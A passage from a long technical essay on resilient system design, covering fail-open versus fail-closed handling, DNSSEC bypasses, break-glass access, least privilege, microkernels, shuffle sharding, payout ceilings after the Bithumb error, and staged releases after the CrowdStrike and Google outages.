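Cloudflare had another large outage on 5 December 2025, again after code hit a condition its programmer hadn't allowed for. Cloudflare then promised "fail-open" error handling, under which a program that receives a corrupt file logs the error and either returns to a known good state or passes traffic without a score. It also expected to let customers choose whether some services fail open or closed. This makes sense, because both H and C belong mostly to the customer. A newspaper would probably rather admit some bots than lose its readers for an hour, and a bank might prefer the opposite.

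According to Cloudflare (2026), by May 2026 its programs fell back on the last good configuration where they could. Where they couldn't, engineers had decided case by case whether each program should fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service was better than none. The bot module, for example, would keep using its old file and, if that file was also unavailable, let traffic through.

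Cloudflare also banned the Rust shortcut outside test code, and AI reviewers flag any new use of it. The ban forces programmers to write code for the error case, but that code can still be wrong. The older software didn't crash this way, but it still gave every visitor a score of zero.

Applied to the payment service, the same order might give these decisions:

| What fails | What the service does | Why |
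|---|---|---|
| The new rules file is unreadable | Keeps the previous file | Yesterday's rules still catch most fraud |
| The fraud check is down, and a known card makes a small payment | Accepts it | The expected fraud costs less than the lost fee |
| The fraud check is down, and any other payment arrives | Refuses it | A thief may have caused the failure |
| The service can't verify the nightly order to pay the shops | Holds the order | A day's delay on $80 million costs about $11,000 in interest at 5 percent a year, while a forged order could take all of it |
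| The list of staff accounts can't update | Keeps the old list for an hour, then refuses logins | The missing update may be the removal of a dismissed employee |

The last row shows a weakness of fail stale. Old data is a poor substitute when the purpose of the update is to take access away. (Moving machines have a different problem, since a car at speed can't simply refuse to continue.)

### A check that refused a whole country

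In the bot module, a failed check should have let traffic through automatically. The July 2026 failure of Albania's internet domain, .al, shows why some checks have to fail closed and stay closed until a person opens them.

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.al into the numerical address of a server. A *resolver* looks up names for users. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that resolvers can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain. The root of the system publishes a fingerprint of .al's key, and .al does the same for the names below it. Operators sometimes have to replace their keys. If .al's new key doesn't match the published fingerprint, the chain breaks, and resolvers that check signatures must reject answers for every signed name under .al, even correct ones.

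*Urgent* (Dichelle, 2026), a message sent to a mailing list for DNS operators on 3 July 2026, reported that three large public resolvers, run by Cloudflare, Google and Quad9, would not return an address for the domain of Dichelle's company. Cloudflare's resolver did return the address when signature checking was switched off. The company's records were intact, and only the signature check was blocking the lookup.

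Cloudflare then configured its resolver to treat .al as unsigned, an exception called a *negative trust anchor*. Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL* (2026) reports that this restored lookups and that the resolver added a new error code to its responses to show that it had bypassed validation.

In *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley make the fullest argument for such a bypass. They discuss a similar failure two months earlier, when Germany's .de domain published bad signatures. They argue that continuing to reject the affected answers would have had no security value, because the fault was public and already being repaired. They accept that the bypass exposed .de names to real forgeries while it lasted. In terms of the rule, p was small, since nearly all the answers that resolvers were rejecting were genuine, and C was the loss of access to millions of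 websites.

Making the bypass automatic would still be a mistake. A forged answer and a botched key change both look like a bad signature to the resolver. If it failed open on every bad signature, it would accept every forgery that DNSSEC is meant to block. Someone has to establish from outside evidence, such as reports from other operators, that the fault lies with the registry and affects everyone. This takes time; the .de signatures went wrong at about 19:30 UTC, and Cloudflare applied its bypass at 22:17.

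A bypass also needs to be temporary. Quad9's *DE ccTLD Issue Identified* (2026) records that Quad9 made the same exception for .de and removed it once the fault appeared to be gone.

### A degraded mode must announce itself

When a resolver bypasses validation, the user gets an address and everything seems to work. The resolver sets a flag only on answers it has validated, so it leaves the flag off during a bypass. But it also leaves the flag off for the many domains that have no signatures, so a missing flag doesn't reveal that the resolver bypassed validation.

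The new code, number 33, fills this gap. In the draft specification *Disclosure of Negative Trust Anchors in DNS Responses*, Farrokhi, Abley and Neuteboom (2026) recommend that operators include it in every affected response. Operators can add a readable explanation, the name of the domain and the time when they expect to lift the exception. The code only helps administrators diagnose faults. It doesn't protect anyone from forged answers, and software must not process an answer differently because of it. The code also isn't signed, so an attacker between the user and the resolver could remove it unless their connection is encrypted or authenticated.

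In general, a system running in a degraded mode must alert the people who can repair it and anyone who would act differently if they knew. In the payment service, a jeweller who sees that a payment went through unchecked can wait a day before posting the ring.

The announcement also has to be accurate. Neuteboom and colleagues admit that during the .de failure, a bug made Cloudflare's resolver report "No Reachable Authority" instead of the real reason for each refusal. An administrator who believed this message would have looked for a network fault.

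This rule matters most for fail stale, which can work well enough at first to hide the failure. Cloudflare's resolver keeps expired answers and uses them when it can't get fresh ones. During the .de failure, this kept many websites reachable, and the rate of successful answers stayed fairly steady throughout. The decline became visible only when engineers removed the expired answers from the graph. An operator who watched only the success rate could have missed the failure of one of the largest domains on the internet.

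The payment service could lose a lot of money this way. If a format change makes every new rules file unreadable, the fraud check keeps using the last good one. Payments still go through, and no monitor raises an alarm. If thieves adapt so that the old rules stop 2 percent less fraud each day than the day before, the service loses only $4,000 on the first day. By the thirtieth day, it is losing about $91,000 a day, and the total has passed $1.5 million.

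The remedy is an alarm based on the age of the data in use. The analysts make 40 edits each working day, so the alarm should alert someone after two hours without a newly accepted file. The designer also needs to set a maximum age, after which the service stops using the data and fails open or closed, whichever she has chosen.

### Fallbacks as a way in

Attackers look for fallbacks because a fallback is usually weaker than what it replaces. The history of encrypted web traffic has two well-known examples.

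A browser and a website encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, whose predecessor, SSL 3.0, dates from 1996. The two sides should agree on the newest version that both support. Some faulty servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't recognise, so browsers tried again with older versions, down to SSL 3.0. This kept those servers reachable, but it also let anyone who controlled the network, for instance in a café, force a *downgrade* to the weakest version by dropping the first few attempts. In 2014 Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz at Google described an attack, POODLE, that used a flaw in SSL 3.0 to recover secrets such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

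In one remedy, the browser marks its second attempt as a fallback, and a server that supports a newer version than the one offered refuses the connection. An attacker can't remove the marker undetected, because the two sides verify their opening messages before they exchange any data. Error code 33 lacks this protection. Browser makers later removed both the retries and SSL 3.0. TLS 1.3, finished in 2018, has a similar safeguard on the server's side. A server that settles for an older version puts a fixed warning value in its reply, and the browser ends the connection if it had offered a newer one.

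The other example concerns *certificates*, the signed files that prove a website's identity. If a thief steals a certificate's secret key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. Browsers used to ask the issuer's server whether a certificate was still valid. These servers were sometimes slow or unreachable, and browser makers didn't want many websites to stop working whenever a server failed, so most browsers accepted the certificate if they got no answer. But a thief has to intercept the victim's traffic to use a stolen key, and a thief who can do that can usually block the query too. Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, described this weakness in 2012 by comparing the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

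The browser makers had judged correctly for ordinary outages, when any given certificate was very unlikely to belong to a thief and refusing certificates would have been very disruptive. But they had relied on that same low probability even though an attacker could also cause the failure.

The remedies remove the browser's need to ask the issuer, while connecting, whether a certificate has been revoked. Google began to send Chrome a list of important revocations in advance, so a browser on a blocked network still has the last list it received. A website can also fetch a dated statement from its issuer that the certificate has not been revoked, and present it along with the certificate. The most thorough remedy is to make certificates expire sooner, because a stolen one then stops working even if nobody revokes it. Browser makers and issuers agreed in 2025 to cut the maximum life of a public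 website certificate in steps, to 200 days from March 2026 and 47 days from March 2029.

### When security locks out the repairers

Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more renewals, and someone can forget any of them. A company with 500 certificates must make 500 renewals a year if each lasts a year, and almost 3,900 if each lasts 47 days. With an error rate of 0.003 for manual work, that means about twelve expired certificates a year instead of one or two. Hochstein says expiry causes failures across the industry "again and again", and gives the 2025 example of Bazel, Google's tool for building software.

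An expired certificate fails closed for everybody at once. A certificate is hardly less trustworthy the day after it expires than the day before, but issuers can stop listing a revoked certificate once it has expired, so a browser that accepted expired certificates might also accept stolen ones. It is better to allow leeway before the deadline. An automatic system can renew each certificate when a third of its life remains and alert a person if the renewal fails. For a 47-day certificate, this leaves about two weeks for a repair. The alarm must not depend on the certificate it monitors, and copies of a service should have certificates that expire on different days.

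An expired certificate is especially hard to replace when it protects the tools for replacing certificates. This is a *circular dependency*, in which a repair needs the thing that has broken. Similarly, if the payment service used its fraud check to screen staff logins, a faulty rules file could stop the analysts from logging in to correct the file.

Cloudflare had loops of this kind. It protects its internal tools with its own security products, and in both of its 2025 outages, according to Cloudflare, security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. In November, customers couldn't log in to their control panel because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test of whether a visitor is human, which was down. Those who weren't already logged in and had no access token for their own programs couldn't change their settings during the outage.

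The designer can find such loops in advance by listing every tool a repair would require, then everything each tool requires in turn, including logins, name lookups, certificates and the chat system where engineers coordinate. Any path that leads back to the service under repair is a loop. She can break some loops by removing a dependency. For the rest she needs *emergency access*, often called "break glass", which is a separate way in that works when the normal controls don't.

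Before the outages, Cloudflare had emergency access for only a handful of people and a limited set of tools. Cloudflare reports that after the outages it audited the tools needed to see, diagnose and change its systems, and built backup routes for authorising staff on 18 key services. After exercises in small teams, more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering department on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare doesn't say how quickly they got in or how many failed, so the drill shows that staff practised but is weaker evidence that they succeeded. The drill was still worthwhile because a route that nobody uses between emergencies can stop working without anyone noticing.

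Emergency access is a way of failing open for a few people, and an attacker might cause an outage in order to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege can reduce this risk through a rule that two people must act together, but enough people must be reachable. If four engineers hold emergency keys and each has a 70 percent chance of being reachable at night, at least two will answer about 92 percent of the time. With eight engineers the figure is 99.9 percent, provided that the outage hasn't also taken down the phones. Issuing eight keys gives a thief more to steal, but the thief would still need two of them to get in.

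Each use of the emergency route should also alert the whole security team at once and leave a record on a separate system that the person using the key can't edit. The access should expire after a few hours, so that it doesn't stay open to intruders if a tired engineer forgets to close it.

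## Limiting what one mistake can reach

If someone leaves the shop's number out of a refund command, the payment service refunds a day's payments for every shop, about $80 million. No fallback starts, because nothing in the service has failed. To limit such damage, the designer has to decide in advance how much each person, program and command can affect.

### Least privilege in practice

Suppose the payment service employs 200 support clerks, and any of them can give refunds for any of the 20,000 shops. The designer could assign 100 shops to each clerk and make the refund command run with that clerk's permissions. A blank shop number would then mean "every shop this clerk handles", and the slip would cost about $400,000. Unlike a check for a particular mistake, least privilege limits the damage even if nobody thought of the blank field.

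The same limits should apply to programs. The fraud check doesn't need the payout key, so a defect in the fraud check shouldn't be able to expose it. *Towards a Periodic Table of Computer System Design Principles* (2025) illustrates this rule with the Internet worm of 1988, a self-copying program that spread between machines because the software it attacked had more privileges than it needed.

The hard part of limiting access is finding out what each task needs. An administrator can record which permissions a program uses over three months and remove the rest, but this may remove one that the program needs only for the annual tax return. Access also tends to grow, because people seldom complain about having too much. Some access has to remain. *Tyche* (2025) points out that isolation is rarely absolute, because the parts of a system have to cooperate.

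### Splitting a program into processes

In an ordinary program, any part can usually read and change all of the program's memory, so a defect in the code that decodes pictures can expose a password that belongs to another part. The operating system keeps separate *processes* (running programs, each with its own memory) apart, so designers can contain a defect by splitting one program into several processes.

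OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, is the classic example. It needs full control of the machine to check passwords and start sessions for any user, but it also has to decode messages from strangers who haven't logged in. *Parallax* (2026) recounts how Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman divided it into an unprivileged process and a privileged *monitor*, connected by a private channel. The unprivileged process handles the stranger's messages and passes any password to the monitor to be checked. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can still send the monitor such requests, but can't perform privileged operations directly.

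The Chrome web browser similarly decodes web pages in processes that can't open the user's files directly, an arrangement known as a *sandbox*. Since 2018 it has also put different websites in different processes, so that a hostile page can't read a bank's page in the next tab. Google estimated that separating websites this way increased memory use by 10 to 13 percent.

Splitting a program into parts creates a new weak point where the parts exchange messages. Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues warn in *Assessing the impact of interface vulnerabilities in compartmentalized software* that many methods of splitting existing software neglect these connections, even though a request that used to come from a trusted part may now come from an attacker. Suppose only the payout program holds the bank key, but it pays whatever the refund program requests. A thief who controls the refund program can then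 steal money without the key. To prevent this, the payout program has to check each request against its own record of the original payment.

Programmers also have to decide where to draw the boundaries. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 deployed systems. It found that compartmentalization still isn't mainstream, and that the deployed systems rely largely on splitting software by hand and on old mechanisms.

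Some developers don't know that their hardware can separate privileged from unprivileged code. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) reports interviews with 22 people who had competed in contests to secure small embedded computers. Nineteen didn't know that the contest's family of chips had this feature. One team had concentrated on avoiding bugs instead, reasoning that a system without bugs would be secure. Contestants may not be typical of professional engineers.

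### A smaller kernel

The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, keeps processes separate, so their safety depends on it. By 2018, the Linux kernel had about 26 million lines of code, all running with full control of the machine. A defect in the driver for a rarely used device can therefore give an attacker control of the whole system. A *microkernel* keeps only the essentials, such as managing memory and passing messages, and runs the drivers, file system and network software as separate processes. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification.

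Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, tried to measure how much this design would help. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public catalogue rated critical as of late 2017, meaning a score of at least 9 out of 10. For each flaw, they asked what an attacker could do to an imaginary application, itself free of bugs, if the same flaw occurred in an operating system built on a microkernel. The application needed a network connection, stored files and a screen. Two of the authors classified each flaw separately, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little information, which left 112:

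| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw can't harm the application | 33 | 29% |
| The flaw can't occur if the kernel has a proof of correctness | 12 | 11% |
| An attacker can only stop a service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker can read or alter data in a service, but can't take over the machine | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless USB devices. On Linux, a malicious packet could crash the kernel or possibly take it over, while on a microkernel it would compromise only the driver. One of the five was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed an electrical connection that also led to the memory holding the phone's start-up software. An attacker could overwrite that software and gain control before any kernel had started.

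Biggs and colleagues emphasise that 96 percent of the flaws would no longer be critical, but that figure includes 43 flaws that could still expose or corrupt data. If a payment company's file service leaks card numbers, the harm is serious even if the leak is confined to that service. The more useful figure is the 57 percent of flaws that would at worst stop a service. Even that figure assumes that the application encrypts what it stores and sends, which Biggs and colleagues admit is a best case.

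The results also call for caution because they are judgements about how a hypothetical operating system would behave, made by members of the group that develops seL4. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. But even a 48 percent reduction would be large for a change of structure alone, with the same bugs in the same drivers.

The main objection to microkernels used to be speed. Those of the 1980s were slow, and IBM lost about $2 billion on an operating system built around one. According to Biggs and colleagues, a request and reply in later designs takes 500 to 800 processor cycles. On a processor running at 3 billion cycles a second, a program making 100,000 such requests a second would spend less than 3 percent of its time on them.

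Proof takes more work. *Microkernels really do improve security* (2018) puts the original verification of seL4 at about 12 person-years, with many more since, and says that the effort grows with the square of the code's size. Linux is 2,600 times as long as seL4, so by that rule proving it would take about 80 million person-years. That is a rough extrapolation, and AI systems now write proofs with much less labour, but even a thousandfold reduction would leave 80,000 person-years. For the foreseeable future, it makes more sense to prove a small kernel correct and use it to contain everything else.

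### The helicopter trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe the programme's work on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 professional testers attacked the original version and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere.

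The helicopter had one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for tasks such as communicating with the ground station and navigating by camera. All the mission software ran as a single program on Linux. Boeing's engineers first moved that program, unchanged, into a *virtual machine* (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This step alone did not improve security, but it let them divide the program among several virtual machines and then rewrite the critical parts, including the encryption, as small separate components. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, expecting it to have vulnerabilities, and let it communicate with the rest of the system only through defined channels.

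In February 2017 the testers attacked again, this time during a flight in Arizona. According to DARPA, two test pilots were on board. The testers had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. They compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

The trial was well designed, because it assumed that an attacker had already broken into one part and tested whether the damage would spread. But it involved only one aircraft and one group of testers, who may have missed a way out of that part. It also can't show how much of the improvement came from seL4, since the engineers rewrote critical components in a safer programming language at the same time. The proofs covered only the kernel and parts of its configuration, and they excluded timing leaks, in which one program infers another's secrets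 from how long operations take.

Isolation also doesn't protect against a bad message on a permitted channel. An attacker who controls the camera can send false images, so the mission software has to check what it receives. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack on drones that threatens both systems built the HACMS way and those that rely only on monitoring the software as it runs.

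Industry has been slow to adopt seL4 since the flight. Eight years later, Collins Aerospace (2025) reported completing an initial integration of the kernel into aircraft mission software.

Much recent research tries to reduce the overhead of isolation with processor support. In a conventional program, a reference to memory is just a number, and a defect can change it to point at someone else's data. In a design called CHERI, each reference is a *capability*, which includes the limits of the memory it can reach. The processor blocks any access outside those limits, and software can't forge a wider capability. This allows several compartments to share one process. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes two implementations: Morello, a server-class research processor that Arm delivered in 2021, and CHERIoT, a Microsoft Research design for small devices with little memory.

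Other projects build compartments without changing the hardware. *EKC* (2025) places a protected compartment inside an ordinary kernel. *Complets* (2026) uses a newer Arm feature, and describes the usual trade-off as one between finer isolation with slower communication and larger programs that run faster. Compartments that share a processor's cache (its small, fast memory) can also leak secrets through timing, which many of these designs do not account for.

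### Separate servers for separate customers

A company can also limit damage by giving different customers different servers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives an example with eight servers, in which one customer sends a request that crashes every server that handles it. If all eight serve everyone, the request moves from one to the next until the whole service is down. If the servers form four fixed pairs and each customer belongs to one pair, the request crashes two servers, and a quarter of the customers lose service.

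Overlapping pairs do better. Eight servers can form

8 × 7 / 2 = 28

different pairs, and the company can spread its customers evenly over all 28. If servers 1 and 2 crash, only the customers assigned to exactly that pair lose both, which is 1 in 28, or 3.6 percent. Another 12 pairs include one of the crashed servers, so 43 percent of customers lose one server and keep the other. The other 15 pairs lose nothing.

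These numbers hold only if the fault stays on the two servers. If an automatic system detects that the customer has no service and moves the customer to a new pair, the request that crashed the first pair moves too, and three such moves could crash all eight servers. The customers' software must also try the second server when the first doesn't answer, and the six remaining servers each need enough spare capacity for 2/7, or about 29 percent, more work.

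Overlapping pairs can also save money because servers need less spare capacity to cover ordinary breakdowns. With fixed pairs, each server must be able to take over all its partner's work, so it normally runs at no more than half its capacity. With overlapping pairs, a broken server's work spreads over the other seven, so each needs room for only a seventh of it. In practice the load is less even. Grafana's *Configure shuffle sharding*, a manual for monitoring software, warns of this in an example where each customer gets four of 50 storage partitions. Two randomly chosen customers in that example have a 71 percent chance of sharing none.

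The advantage grows quickly with the number of servers. AWS's name service, Route 53, assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two servers, so an attack that overwhelms one domain's four servers leaves every other domain with at least two.

Overlapping groups expose more data, however, if the bad request lets the attacker read everything on the two servers instead of crashing them. He would see the data of a quarter of the customers with fixed pairs, but with overlapping pairs he would see the data of everyone who shares at least one server with him, which is 13 of the 28 pairs, or 46 percent. The payment service could reasonably use overlapping groups for the machines that answer shops' requests and fixed groups for the ones that store card numbers.

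### Ceilings on amounts

Least privilege and isolation don't help when an authorised person uses the right program for its proper purpose but types the wrong amount. To guard against that mistake, the software also needs to limit the amount it accepts.

On 6 February 2026, an employee of Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, typed "bitcoin" instead of "won" as the unit when entering the rewards for a small promotion. Kim (2026), in *South Korea Crypto Exchange Bithumb Says System Flaws Led to $40 Billion*, reports that the exchange meant to give away 620,000 won, or about $426. It instead credited customers with 620,000 bitcoin, which was worth over $40 billion and was about 15 times the amount of bitcoin it held.

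According to the company's timeline, given by Hwang in *Bithumb*, the credits went out at 19:00 and staff noticed them at 19:20. Staff began to block trading and withdrawals at 19:35 and had blocked every affected account by 19:40. By then some recipients had sold 1,788 bitcoin, and the price on the exchange had dropped by 17 percent. Bithumb took back the other 618,212 bitcoin, 99.7 percent of the total, and by the next day had recovered about 93 percent of the value of the bitcoin sold. It later paid customers about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

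The high recovery rate depended heavily on luck. The credits were entries in Bithumb's ledger, which it could reverse, and it found that nobody had moved any of them to an outside wallet. If a few recipients had withdrawn bitcoin in those 35 minutes instead of selling it, they could have taken real coins that belonged to other customers, and Bithumb would have had no technical way to get them back.

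According to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026), Bithumb's chief executive told parliament that payouts used to need approval from several people, but that this step was lost during a system upgrade. He said the company had also failed to set up a separate account to limit what a promotion could pay. When a lawmaker asked whether the same error could have credited 10 million bitcoin, nearly half of all the bitcoin that can ever exist, the chief executive replied, "In theory, yes." Kim Kyung-min (2026) adds that Bithumb had already made two smaller mistaken payouts.

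The chief executive also admitted that the software hadn't compared the payout with the exchange's holdings. That check would have set too high a limit. Most winners received 2,000 bitcoin each, so if the software had checked the credits one at a time against holdings of 42,000, the first 21 winners would still have received about $3 billion in total. If the credits had been paid from an account containing only the promotion's 620,000 won, the first one would have failed. A limit should be based on what the task is supposed to spend, because a company's total assets are almost always far larger.

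Regulators then inspected the country's five largest exchanges. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) found that three of them compared their ledgers with their holdings only once a day. Chae (2026), in *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로*, adds that four did not automatically check payouts against the plan, and that four made payouts on one person's approval. The commission said it would require exchanges to compare ledgers with holdings every five minutes, halt automatically after a large mismatch, and use software that blocks any payout whose unit or quantity differs from the plan.

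The last requirement is the most valuable. A comparison every five minutes would have caught the error about 15 minutes before Bithumb's staff did, but it finds errors only after the money has moved, and some customers sold within minutes.

### Ceilings for the payment service

Suppose the payment service normally refunds 2 percent of payments, which makes 40,000 refunds and $1.6 million a day. An average shop takes $4,000 a day. The designer might choose these ceilings:

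| What it limits | Ceiling | Mistake it contains | When it gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund | The original payment | $5,000 typed for $50 | Almost never |
| One refund command | $20,000 in total | A blank shop number | A large shop recalls a product |
| All refunds in any 60 minutes | $300,000 | A program that repeats small refunds | The Monday after a big sale |
| The nightly order to the bank | What the service owes the shops that day | A misplaced decimal point | Staff correct an earlier underpayment |

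The refund command has to add up the total before it pays anybody. It can then reject a blank shop number without paying out any money, whereas a command that counts as it pays would stop only after paying out $20,000. The hourly limit has to apply to any 60-minute period, because a limit that resets on the hour would allow $300,000 at 9:59 and another $300,000 at 10:01.

The ceilings belong in the payout program, which every refund has to pass through. If they exist only in the form on the clerk's screen, a program that sends commands directly will bypass them. Ceilings in the payout program still can't stop a thief who has copied the payout key and sends orders straight to the bank. To guard against that, the company can ask the bank to refuse orders above a fixed sum, or orders to accounts that the company added in the last two days.

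A second person can approve exceptions, but this takes time. If every refund needed one extra minute from a colleague, 40,000 refunds a day would take 667 hours, or the full-time work of 83 people. If only refunds above $500 needed approval, and one in 400 was that large, approvals would take less than two hours a day. The Korean regulator also wants the level of approval to rise with the amount. Approvers are also likely to check more carefully when requests are rare, since a person who approves hundreds of refunds a day will probably stop reading them.

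Ceilings are by far the easiest of these protections to add. A programmer can add one in a day, while partitioning needs more machines or at least more careful planning, and rebuilding software on a verified kernel can take years. A company should usually start with ceilings and narrower permissions, and save the more demanding kinds of isolation for the parts that hold keys or accept input from outsiders.

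### How limits wear away

The payment service's four regions have separate machines, but if all four use the same administrator password, a thief who steals it in one region can enter the other three. Shared logins also weaken least privilege. If the 200 clerks all log in as "support", the system can't restrict each of them to 100 shops, and its records won't show which clerk gave a refund. Separate credentials are more work, because someone has to issue, renew and withdraw each one.

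A shared control system can also cancel the benefit of separate machines. All four regions load the same rules file, so separating them protects against a fire in one building but not against a bad threshold in the file. Cloudflare's oversized feature file spread in the same way. Microsoft 365's partitions also failed to contain an outage, which a later section describes. The designer should list everything that can change all the partitions at once, including passwords, settings files and software installation tools.

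Exceptions weaken limits more slowly. Suppose a clerk falls ill and a colleague has to cover her shops. The quickest solution is to give the colleague access to every shop, and afterwards nobody remembers to revoke it. If this happens four times a week, with a different colleague each time, then within a year all 200 clerks can refund any shop, and a blank shop number again costs $80 million. Each exception was reasonable at the time. The simplest remedy is to make every exception expire automatically, in this case after two days, so that the extra access ends even if everyone forgets about it.

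A limit can also disappear all at once, as Bithumb's approval step did during the upgrade. Nobody is likely to notice, because the limit has no visible effect on a normal day. The payment service can detect the loss by submitting a $30,000 refund command for an imaginary shop every morning and raising an alarm if it goes through.

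## Releasing changes in stages and undoing them

The payment service's refund ceilings don't protect it from a faulty rules file, which reaches all four regions within a minute. The designer can contain that kind of mistake with staged release, which starts each change on a small share of the system.

### How a staged release works

Before releasing a change, the team decides which measurements will show whether it works. Cloudflare requires each software team to define these in advance, along with a plan for widening the release and the steps to take if the release fails. For the payment service, the measurements might be the share of requests that end in an error, how long each request takes, and the share of payments refused.

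The release system then gives the new version to perhaps 1 percent of shops, waits, and compares their measurements with those of shops still on the old version. Both sets of measurements have to cover the same minutes, because a rise in errors at noon may only reflect the lunchtime rush. If the two sets match, the system widens the release to 10 percent and compares again. If they differ by more than the team allows, it does an automatic *rollback*, putting the old version back without waiting for a person to decide.

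Suppose a change breaks every request, and it takes 15 minutes to find and reverse. Released everywhere, it causes 15 minutes of full outage, or about 20,800 failed payments. Released to 1 percent of requests, it costs the equivalent of

15 minutes × 0.01 = 9 seconds

of full outage, or about 208 payments. Even if the smaller number of complaints delayed the discovery to a full hour, the cost would be only 36 seconds.

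Faults that affect few requests are harder to catch. If a fault hits one request in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once in n requests is 1 − 0.9999^n, which reaches 95 percent at about n = 30,000. The payment service's 1 percent stage handles 20,000 payments a day, so the team would have to wait a day and a half to reach that number. A 10 percent stage would reach it in less than four hours.

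The fault may also have to appear more than once before the team can detect it. If one payment in 1,000 already fails for ordinary reasons, the fault raises the rate from 10 failures in 10,000 to 11. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the team needs about 1.6 million payments in each group. Together, the groups would need more than a day and a half of the whole service's traffic. A fault this rare does little harm per hour unless each case is very serious, such as showing one customer's card number to another.

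The measurements can also miss a change that makes the service too permissive. A 1 percent stage reveals a fraud threshold of 8 within a minute or two, but a threshold of 800 is harder to detect because it refuses no payments. If the service normally refuses one payment in 1,000, the first stage must process about 3,000 payments without a refusal before the result looks suspicious, which takes more than three and a half hours. Running the new rules on a copy of yesterday's 2 million payments before release is much faster, and would show that they refuse none.

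Cloudflare says it releases new software first to its own employees and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans. This puts the least important traffic at risk first, but employees and free customers may not use the features that a large bank depends on. Even if a release causes no visible problems in those stages, it still needs monitoring when it reaches the bank.

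### Keeping the way back open

Rollback works only if the old version can still run. Suppose a new version of the refund program stores its records in a format that the old version can't read. Rolling back after an hour would make that hour's refunds unreadable. The team can avoid this by splitting the change into two releases. The first lets the program read both formats and changes nothing else. Once that version is running everywhere, the second starts writing the new format, and the team can undo it without losing any records.

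Chen and colleagues classified serious incidents at Microsoft's AI services. Engineers ended 15.2 percent of them by rollback and only 7.6 percent by fixing code, although code bugs had caused 21.5 percent. A code fix takes longer because engineers have to write, test and release it. The figures don't show how often rollback would have worked if engineers had tried it, and rollback can help only when a recent change caused the problem.

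### Three updates that skipped the stages

Many companies release code in stages but send out data and settings all at once. This difference contributed to three of the largest recent outages.

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of attack and runs partly in the Windows kernel. New versions of its code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike also sent out small data files describing new attack techniques, and these skipped the stages.

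CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong with a file released for its Falcon software on 19 July 2024. The file format defined 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every earlier file had allowed any value in the 21st field, so Falcon had never tried to read the missing one. The new file required a specific value there, so Falcon read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The program that checked files before release missed the error because it, too, was built on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

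According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then the file had crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide (The Hacker News, 2024). Withdrawing it didn't repair them, because Falcon loads early when Windows starts, and many machines crashed again on every restart before they could receive a correction. Staff had to delete the file by hand. The number of Windows installations online didn't return to about 99 percent of its usual level until 29 July.

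CrowdStrike had trusted the file partly because a stress test and four earlier files had gone well, but none of them had used the 21st field. Afterwards, the company added the missing checks to the code and began releasing these data files in stages too. Each file now goes to a small test group and then to larger ones, and the company waits at each stage to gather measurements. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files.

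Google's outage on 12 June 2025 began with code that had gone through every stage of a staged release. Ventrata, a company that uses Google's cloud, reproduces Google's report in a notice to its customers, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). A program called Service Control checks whether each request to the cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The new code would crash if it read a blank field, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. No such policy existed yet, so the faulty code never ran during the staged release.

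Two weeks later, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. The database copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control began to crash and restart in all of them. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new code had an off switch, which they had ready about 25 minutes after the incident began and had applied everywhere within 40 minutes. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many programs were restarting that they overloaded the database. Google declared the incident over after 7 hours and 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates.

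Google's main remedy for code is the *feature flag*, a setting that keeps new code switched off until engineers turn it on for one region or group at a time. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it affected customers. For data, it promised to copy changes gradually enough to detect problems, even when a setting has to apply worldwide. It also promised to make Service Control fail open.

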